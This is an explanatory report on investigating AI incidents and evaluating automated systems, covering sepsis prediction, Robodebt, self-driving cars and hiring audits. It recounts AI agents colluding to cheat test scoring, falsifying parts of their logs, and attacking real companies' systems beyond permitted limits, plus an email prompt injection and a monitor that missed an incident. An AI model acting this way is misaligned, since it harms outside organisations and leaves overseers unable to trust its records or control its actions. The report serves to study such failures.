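| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, record of changes, the model itself | Whether a recent change introduced the fault, and whether the fault recurs |
| Information on tools, such as a web browser | What each tool allowed, its errors, its state before and after | Whether a tool failed or gave the agent more power than it needed |

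An investigation can stall without the system's logs and the model's written reasoning, even when the basic facts are public. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the email's commands from its user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed the email's anyway. According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators would need both kinds of evidence to diagnose the fault and check whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

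The next step is to build a timeline that starts well before the harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI, along with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the attack to July 11, but traces its origin to messages the agents had been exchanging since July 8, although OpenAI had tried to keep them separate. The messages were about how to cheat the test's automated scoring, and the attack grew out of the agents' effort to do so.

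A timeline is also only as reliable as the records behind it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Investigators can partly guard against this by comparing an agent's logs with records the agent could not edit, such as those of the organization it attacked. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

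Investigators then ask whether the harm would have happened without each factor. For most accidents they can only reason about this, but they can rerun an AI model from a saved point just before the harmful action. A model may respond differently to the same input, so they need many reruns with the factor and many without it. If X is the factor, its estimated effect is

P(harmful action | X present) − P(harmful action | X removed)

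where P is the share of reruns in which the model takes the action. The reruns without X stand in for the missing control group. They estimate only what the model would have done, though, and not what would then have happened to the people affected.

This test often identifies more than one cause. Suppose an agent deletes files because it misread an instruction and because it had permission to delete anything. Removing either factor would have prevented the loss, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100. The test can also miss a cause. If two web pages contain the same malicious command, removing only one changes nothing, so each page looks harmless until the investigator removes both.

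In the example of the deleted files, the excessive permission is a technical cause, and the organisational cause might be that nobody had to approve it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for companies to preserve records of approvals, safeguards and design changes as well as technical logs. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering also had both kinds of cause. OpenAI had changed how it rewarded the model and then trusted A/B tests over its testers' doubts.

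### One faulty adviser and three investigators

Several explanations may fit the same harm, so investigators work out what trace each would leave and look for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case. A financial firm uses an AI assistant that another company developed. Over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The table gives the possible causes they list and traces each might leave.

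| Possible cause | Trace to look for |
|---|---|
| Corrupted examples in the model's fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job) | The steering continues with clean documents and prompts, and similar examples appear in the training data |
| A false document in the files the assistant consults | The steering stops when investigators remove the document |
| Hidden commands in something the assistant read | The commands appear in the logged text before the bad advice |
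| An update to the model | The steering begins with the update, and the old version doesn't reproduce it |
| Weak controls on transactions | The control logs show a missing, failed or inadequate check |

The firm has the logs, prompts, documents and transaction records, but not the model's internals. It tests a suspicious document and finds that the document alone does not reproduce the steering. It also finds that the transaction checks ran as configured, although they may have been badly designed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the firm's conclusions medium confidence, because the firm has narrowed down the causes within its own software but can't look for a fault inside the model.

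The developer can examine the weights and training data, and it links the steering to corrupted fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give this conclusion high confidence, but they warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspicious examples and see whether the steering disappears. The Decoder reports that METR recommends experiments of this kind for the most thorough investigations.

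A regulator sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs, plus whatever the firm hands over. It can build a substitute model that imitates the assistant and show that the harmful advice is systematic, but it can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the material the firm gave the model, so it has low confidence in its conclusion. The developer has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so the regulator may be testing a system that never gave the bad advice. To prevent this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, dated record that ties each output to the exact model version, settings and documents that produced it.

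The confidence levels are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the method on a large set of real investigations. Investigators with access to the evidence may also be biased. The developer in the example finds a fault in its own product, but a real developer might have stopped looking once it heard about the suspicious document in the firm's files. The firm has the opposite incentive, to blame the product. It helps if a report states what evidence supports each claim and who held that evidence, as the firm's report does in the example.

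### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic had far more evidence than most investigators when it examined incidents involving its own Claude models. In each incident, a model was attempting a security exercise that required it to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it entered real outside systems. The incidents happened during testing rather than ordinary public use, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

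Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model entered unrelated organizations' systems and stopped after recognizing a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's system and read one person's private information.

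Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three of the four cases, mainly as operational failures in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added the fourth case and revised this conclusion. The company acknowledged that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

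For the assessment, Anthropic's researchers read the models' actions and written reasoning, questioned the models at intermediate points and analysed their internal activity. They also reran three of the incidents from key moments with parts of the record changed. The results for Opus 4.7 show how such reruns can separate two explanations:

| Change to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
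|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added registration details of a long-established business | 67% |
| Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added an operator's message forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already described its target as real, and more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The notice cut the rate by 46 percentage points, and in nearly all the remaining cases the model only read information. Its assumption that it had permission therefore mattered much more than any doubt that the target was real.

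Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received, without the surrounding record, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence of real systems only about 1% of the time. The model could recognize the evidence, so a simple lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for how rarely it did so during the incident.

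When the researchers added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the plan in every rerun only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent message, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since.

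Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, concealed their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, researchers who follow up on alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. In this case, Anthropic's follow-up led it to a more worrying explanation than its first.

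A good outcome can mislead investigators too. The internal research model stopped by itself after recognizing a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two thirds of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). But if the same tendencies kept it going in every stretch, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

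The setup of the tests also mattered. All four exercises came from the same outside partner, and none of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to touch. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when it could no longer reach its target, but another configuration error prevented this, and it tried seven more times. In reruns where Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target.

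Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. That seems right for these four, but it doesn't mean the connection was the only cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Testers had deliberately given it access, so correcting a faulty connection would not have prevented those actions.

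### What Anthropic's account leaves open

The reruns are much better evidence than the models' own explanations, but they have weaknesses. Anthropic changed the record partway through, so a model might continue behaving badly because the record contained its earlier bad behaviour. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results, and its staff couldn't check every classification. Its tools for interpreting a model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about the simulation.

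Nobody can directly observe a model's true reason for its behavior, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding out why models behave in worrying ways, looks for agreement between independent experiments. By that standard, the evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is fairly strong, but the evidence that the model knew it was doing harm is much weaker.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in the models' training. Biased reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common as training progressed. Adding training exercises aimed at better behaviour reduced the biased reasoning, which may explain why newer models do better, but this does not necessarily show what originally caused it.

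The company also chose which records to search. Its first search, through about 141,000 test records, missed the fourth incident, from January 2026. It later searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. This second search found all four incidents again and no others of similar severity, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't tell what it might have missed. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated, and a search that relies on Claude could conceivably make the same mistake.

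Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But it withdrew a more reassuring explanation and published the full Mythos 5 record, so others can check what that model did, though they can't repeat the analyses that require access to its internals or training data. The assessment also focuses on the models' behaviour, so it does little to explain why nobody noticed for months that supposedly isolated tests had internet access.

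METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and additional records. METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows how a company can shape an outside investigation. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. The researchers spent six days on site, answered seven agreed questions and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that any important removals are noted in it.

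In a different assessment at Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, outsiders had good access but could publish little of what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still cannot check the conclusion.

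### Rates, benefits and harms nobody reports

The findings of an investigation are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's first search found six runs in which a model had entered outside systems, or about four per 100,000 records. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where people rarely ask Claude to break into a computer and safeguards are in place. The rate isn't reliable for tests either, since the search missed an incident and the records may include runs that never had a working connection.

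Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by exceeding its permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This suggests that the newer models are safer in that situation, but doesn't show how often the situation will occur.

Investigations start from harm, so they leave out benefits. If an agent deletes one company's files and prevents costly mistakes at a hundred others, only the deletion will prompt an inquiry. Slow harms are also hard to investigate. A gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, for instance, has no obvious starting point for a timeline, and people may never think to preserve evidence of it.

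Other incidents are never discovered. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services. A company relying only on automated monitoring would have missed many of these, at least for a time. The study's figures cannot include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

### Why the number of recorded incidents can rise

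Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect incidents across companies from news reports, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. They can alert evaluators to new problems, but they rarely contain the logs needed to establish a cause. They are also poor measures of whether AI is becoming more dangerous. As with user reports, the count depends on how many incidents people report as well as how many occur, and it also grows with use. If use doubles, the share of incidents recorded rises from 10% to 15%, and the rate of incidents per use falls by a third, the database will gain twice as many new cases as before (2 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 2), even though each use has become safer.

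The AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a public leaderboard, which can raise the number of recorded incidents even if AI systems have not become more dangerous. Companies may also start searching their old records. Anthropic published its first three cases nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and its January incident became public only in September. A chart arranged by date of disclosure would therefore show a rise in incidents in summer 2026 that was partly due to companies searching their records. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in a May 2026 report, after four companies had given it non-public information. A database that relied on news reports could not have included any cases that the companies had kept private.

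The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Reporting laws differ in a similar way. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Together, these cases could count as five incidents or more than 700.

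To interpret a trend, an evaluator would need a stable definition of what counts as a case, a reasonably constant effort to find cases, and a measure of how much the same systems were used. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording near misses, and no agreement on whether incident reports should explain causes or just identify cases worth investigating. A brief report may be enough to start an investigation, but the cause may remain unknown if the company deletes its logs before anyone reads the report.

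## Outside checks on earlier automated systems

In the incident investigations of 2026, outsiders depended on what AI companies agreed to show them. Outsiders have also evaluated several older automated systems, sometimes with much less cooperation from the operators. Hospital researchers tested a commercial program that predicts sepsis, inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands examined how governments reclaimed welfare payments, and several teams compared self-driving cars with human drivers. In New York, academics and state auditors evaluated a law on automated hiring tools rather than the tools themselves.

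### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that often kills hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside Epic had published a test of its accuracy.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published the first one in June 2021. They were not responding to a scandal. Their own hospital used the model and kept its scores, so they could compare the scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with the patients' records. Their main measure was the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it:

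AUROC = P(score of a patient with sepsis > score of a patient without sepsis)

Researchers found that Epic's sepsis prediction tool scored 0.63 on a scale where a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis. In 183 stays, the model flagged a patient with sepsis whom doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

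Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came too late. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model and that the hospital's threshold was low. Poor tuning could explain the low AUROC. The threshold affects the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any single threshold.

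A second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, supported the suspicion that the model's predictions depended on what doctors had already done. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

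Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adapt to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The hospitals kept calculating the old scores in the background, so both versions scored the same patients.

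| Test | Version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | Original | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | Original | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2024, whole hospital stay | Original | 0.87 |
| Michigan, 2024, before signs met the criteria for sepsis | Original | 0.62 |
| Michigan, 2024, before a blood culture order | Original | 0.53 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Original | 0.65 to 0.84 |
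| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Revised | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The revised model was better at every site, and it remained fairly accurate (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. It still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Its accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

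The revision dealt with several of the criticisms, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the Michigan study caused it. In August 2025, four years after the first validation, more than 100 health care organizations still used the old model, compared with 95 that used the new one.

These studies measured predictive accuracy, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to estimate the effect on deaths. A poor predictor could still help patients if its alerts made staff act sooner, or harm them if staff learned to ignore alerts. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Epic pointed to research at the hospital group Prisma Health that had linked Epic's system to lower sepsis mortality. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal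 Medicine* describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag, combined with a message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, though the message may have mattered as much as the prediction.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with an average from their tax records:

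assumed income per fortnight = annual income / 26

If the average was higher than the income a recipient had reported, the department asked the recipient to prove that the reported figure was correct, and demanded money back if they did not. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income would be $26,000, so the system would assign them $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. The government recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS.

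LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". But the proposal that Cabinet's spending committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

By the end of 2016, public criticism had grown enough for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, to open an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that a royal commission later criticised the acting Ombudsman for not seeking outside legal advice, and found that the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

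The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry. It also found that an official at Human Services had misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in court.

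The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman's report and ran for more than two years, until the government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government then cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. A weak outside evaluation may have been worse than none, because officials could cite it in response to critics.

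A new government set up the royal commission into Robodebt in August 2022. The commission could compel evidence, and it received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023). It found that the scheme was flawed from the start, often produced inaccurate results and caused suffering to recipients and their families. It made 57 recommendations, including the creation of a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

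An investigator with a person's fortnightly payslips could show that a debt was wrong by working out what the law allowed and comparing it with the demand, without needing a control group. Estimating how much illness or hardship the demands caused would have been much harder, because many recipients were already in difficulty.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit and pick out the riskiest for staff to check. Applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher risk scores. Officials added to the problem by treating groups of parents as fraudsters without individual proof and reclaiming a whole year's benefit over small mistakes.

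In 2017 a lawyer inside the authority advised it to compensate parents in one group of cases, and the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of them, but most waited years for redress. The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict repayment rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept raising the issue, and in late 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

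### Why internal warnings led nowhere

Both governments had received clear warnings years before these inquiries. In Australia, the people who gave the warnings often had no power over the scheme. Social Services understood the law, but Human Services was building the system. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared the concern but felt there was too little time to stop.

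Officials could also avoid finalising unwelcome advice. The New Daily (2023) reports that in 2018 Social Services received legal advice that witnesses called "catastrophic" for Robodebt and left it in draft, which lawyers told the royal commission was common practice. In 2017 a government lawyer had felt pressure to write a more favourable opinion. Outsiders normally couldn't have seen any of this, because legal advice and Cabinet papers are confidential.

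The warnings were easier to dismiss because they were legal opinions, which could be answered with other legal opinions. A measured error rate would have been harder to dispute. Human Services could have measured one by checking a few hundred debts against payslips. Nobody was required to do this before the scheme expanded, and an official who volunteered would have put expected budget savings at risk. The Dutch authority could have checked a sample of its fraud accusations in the same way.

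### Self-driving cars and human drivers

Self-driving cars are easier to evaluate because the US government requires companies to report their crashes. NHTSA, the road safety agency that had already evaluated brake lights and stability control, ordered the reporting in June 2021. The agency could then collect crash data without waiting for a scandal at each company or persuading companies to share it.

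The reports still depend on companies' honesty. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian after another vehicle knocked the person into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Like counts of AI incidents, raw crash counts grow with use. Tesla accounts for most reports on driver-assistance systems, for example, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this mainly to the size of Tesla's fleet. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which companies don't have to supply under NHTSA's order. Studies of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, use the mileage the company publishes.

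They also need a rate for human drivers. American police record about 6.7 million crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles. Comparing Waymo with this number would be wrong for several reasons:

- Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive a million miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in two million miles, but each car has crashed once in one million. Researchers therefore count crashed vehicles rather than crashes.
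- Waymo drives in cities, on particular kinds of road and in passenger cars. The national figure includes lorries and rural motorways, so researchers select or reweight the human data to match.
- People often don't tell the police about minor crashes, whereas companies have to report theirs to NHTSA. Researchers therefore raise the human rate to allow for missing reports.

If u is the share of human crashes that the police never hear about, the benchmark is

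human rate = police-reported crashed vehicles / [(1 − u) × miles driven]

If u is one third, the true human rate is 1.5 times the police figure. A company whose rate is 80% below the adjusted benchmark is then 70% below the unadjusted one (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3). A disputed value of u could therefore change the advantage substantially, but it would have to be very wrong to remove an advantage this large.

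*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the main results:

| Outcome | Waymo miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 7.1 million | −55% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | −80% |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | −88% |
| Insurance claims for injury | 25.3 million | −92% |

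The claims study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance and found reductions of 86% and 90%. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they are a better measure of how often Waymo causes harm than of how often its passengers are in a crash.

A 2025 study extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

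Waymo's own researchers wrote the crash studies, and the insurance company Swiss Re wrote the claims study with Waymo. Waymo's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and others can redo much of the analysis because the crash reports are public. But Waymo helped choose the benchmark and the adjustments, and outsiders have to trust its figures for much of the mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. If a company's total crash rate falls by half and its intersection crash rate falls by 90%, intersection crashes might shrink from 30% of its crashes to 6%. Federal reports from driverless cars between 2021 and 2024 show a pattern consistent with Waymo's results. But this doesn't show that the cars are safer overall, because intersection crashes would also become a smaller share if other crashes became more common.

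Independent analysts disagree about which human drivers to compare driverless taxis with. The average across all drivers includes drunk drivers and teenagers, and a city might reasonably expect a robot taxi to do better than that average. Chen and Shladover compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, who do the same job on the same streets.

The other main dispute is about deaths, on which the evidence is still weak, although there is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, has long argued that companies have driven too few miles to say whether their cars kill fewer people. Waymo had reached 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. At the 2022 American average of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.3 deaths over that distance. If Waymo were exactly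 as dangerous as the average driver, it would still have a 10% chance of no deaths (e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10). The national average is also an imperfect comparison because city streets have a different death rate from the country as a whole.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias. Employers must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

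impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

The law took effect in July 2023, and researchers soon looked for the audits. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found audit results from five companies in the first months. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 published audits by the end of six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

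The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs qualify. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* also found that nearly all published ratios were above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

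In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

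The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. These employers were making at least some effort to comply, so the audit doesn't show how many others were evading the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so it is unlikely to find much evidence of non-compliance.

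None of this work measured whether the law reduced discrimination. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools, but this helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less biased. To find out whether discrimination fell, an evaluator would need hiring outcomes in New York and in comparable cities from before and after July 2023, and the law doesn't require anyone to collect them.

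### What made these evaluations possible

| Case | Trigger | Time from first use to main outside findings | Compulsory data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | Researchers' initiative | 3 years | None needed, as the hospital had the records | Doctors' own recognition of sepsis, and later the old model |
| Robodebt | Scandal and a change of government | 8 years | Documents and testimony | The correct debt for each person |
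| Dutch benefits | Scandal | About 7 years | Documents and testimony | The benefit each family was due |
| Self-driving cars | Federal reporting order | Continuous after 2021 | Crash reports, but not mileage | Human drivers, after adjustment |
| New York law | New law, then a state audit | Under 1 year for researchers, 2.5 for the audit | Published audits, if employers consider themselves covered | None for discrimination |

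The sepsis researchers worked for a customer that held both the predictions and the outcomes, and they could publish without the operator's permission, so they needed neither a scandal nor legal powers. Few customers of an AI company are in that position, and a hospital without statisticians could not have done the same study.

Legal powers helped only when they covered the right information. NHTSA receives crash reports from every company but lacks a common record of mileage. New York requires publication but lets employers decide whether the requirement applies to them. In Australia, the Ombudsman asked for the decisive legal advice and received a misleading account of it. The royal commission obtained the instructions behind that advice and could see that the account was false.

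Only the benefits inquiries depended on a scandal, and they took the longest. A scandal requires victims who know they have been harmed and can find each other. People targeted by Robodebt at least had a letter demanding a specific sum, but rejected job applicants usually get no such evidence. A hiring tool could therefore discriminate for years without anyone knowing they had reason to complain.

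## Who should conduct the evaluation

The researchers who first tested Epic's sepsis model worked for a hospital that held all the records, and they had nothing to lose from a bad result. Few evaluators of AI have both the records and that independence. Developers have the records but also have a product to sell, and most outsiders don't have the records.

| Evaluator | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to have findings acted on |
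|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Strong on the model, weaker on health or jobs | None | Can change the product at once |
| Regulator that made the rule | Whatever the law lets it demand | Knows the rule well | Low | Can amend the rule |
| Separate office inside the regulator | The same | Can hire specialists in evaluation | Moderate | Depends on the agency's leaders |
| Audit office or legislature | Often has legal powers | General | High towards the agency, lower towards party politics | Publicity, and in a legislature's case new laws |
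| Accident investigation board | Strong after an accident | Deep in one field | High | Can only recommend |
| Paid private auditor | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Varies | Doubtful if the client chooses and pays | Little, unless a regulator acts on the report |
| Academics | Public data, or whatever a company offers | Strong on causal methods | Usually high | Publication only |

An independent evaluator's weaknesses are easier to fix than a company's. A law can give an outsider access to the company's records, and funding can pay for expertise, but a company will always have a stake in the results of a study of its own product. It therefore makes sense to start with an independent evaluator and give it the access and expertise it lacks.

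### Companies that test their own products

The best evidence on self-evaluation comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. Yet they did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random. Sponsors must therefore influence results in ways these checks miss. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival, or it might do nothing improper and simply pay for trials it expects to succeed.

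Companies and researchers can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, could measure this because the US drug regulator had its own record of 74 trials. The regulator had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to the companies and how much to journals rejecting unexciting results.

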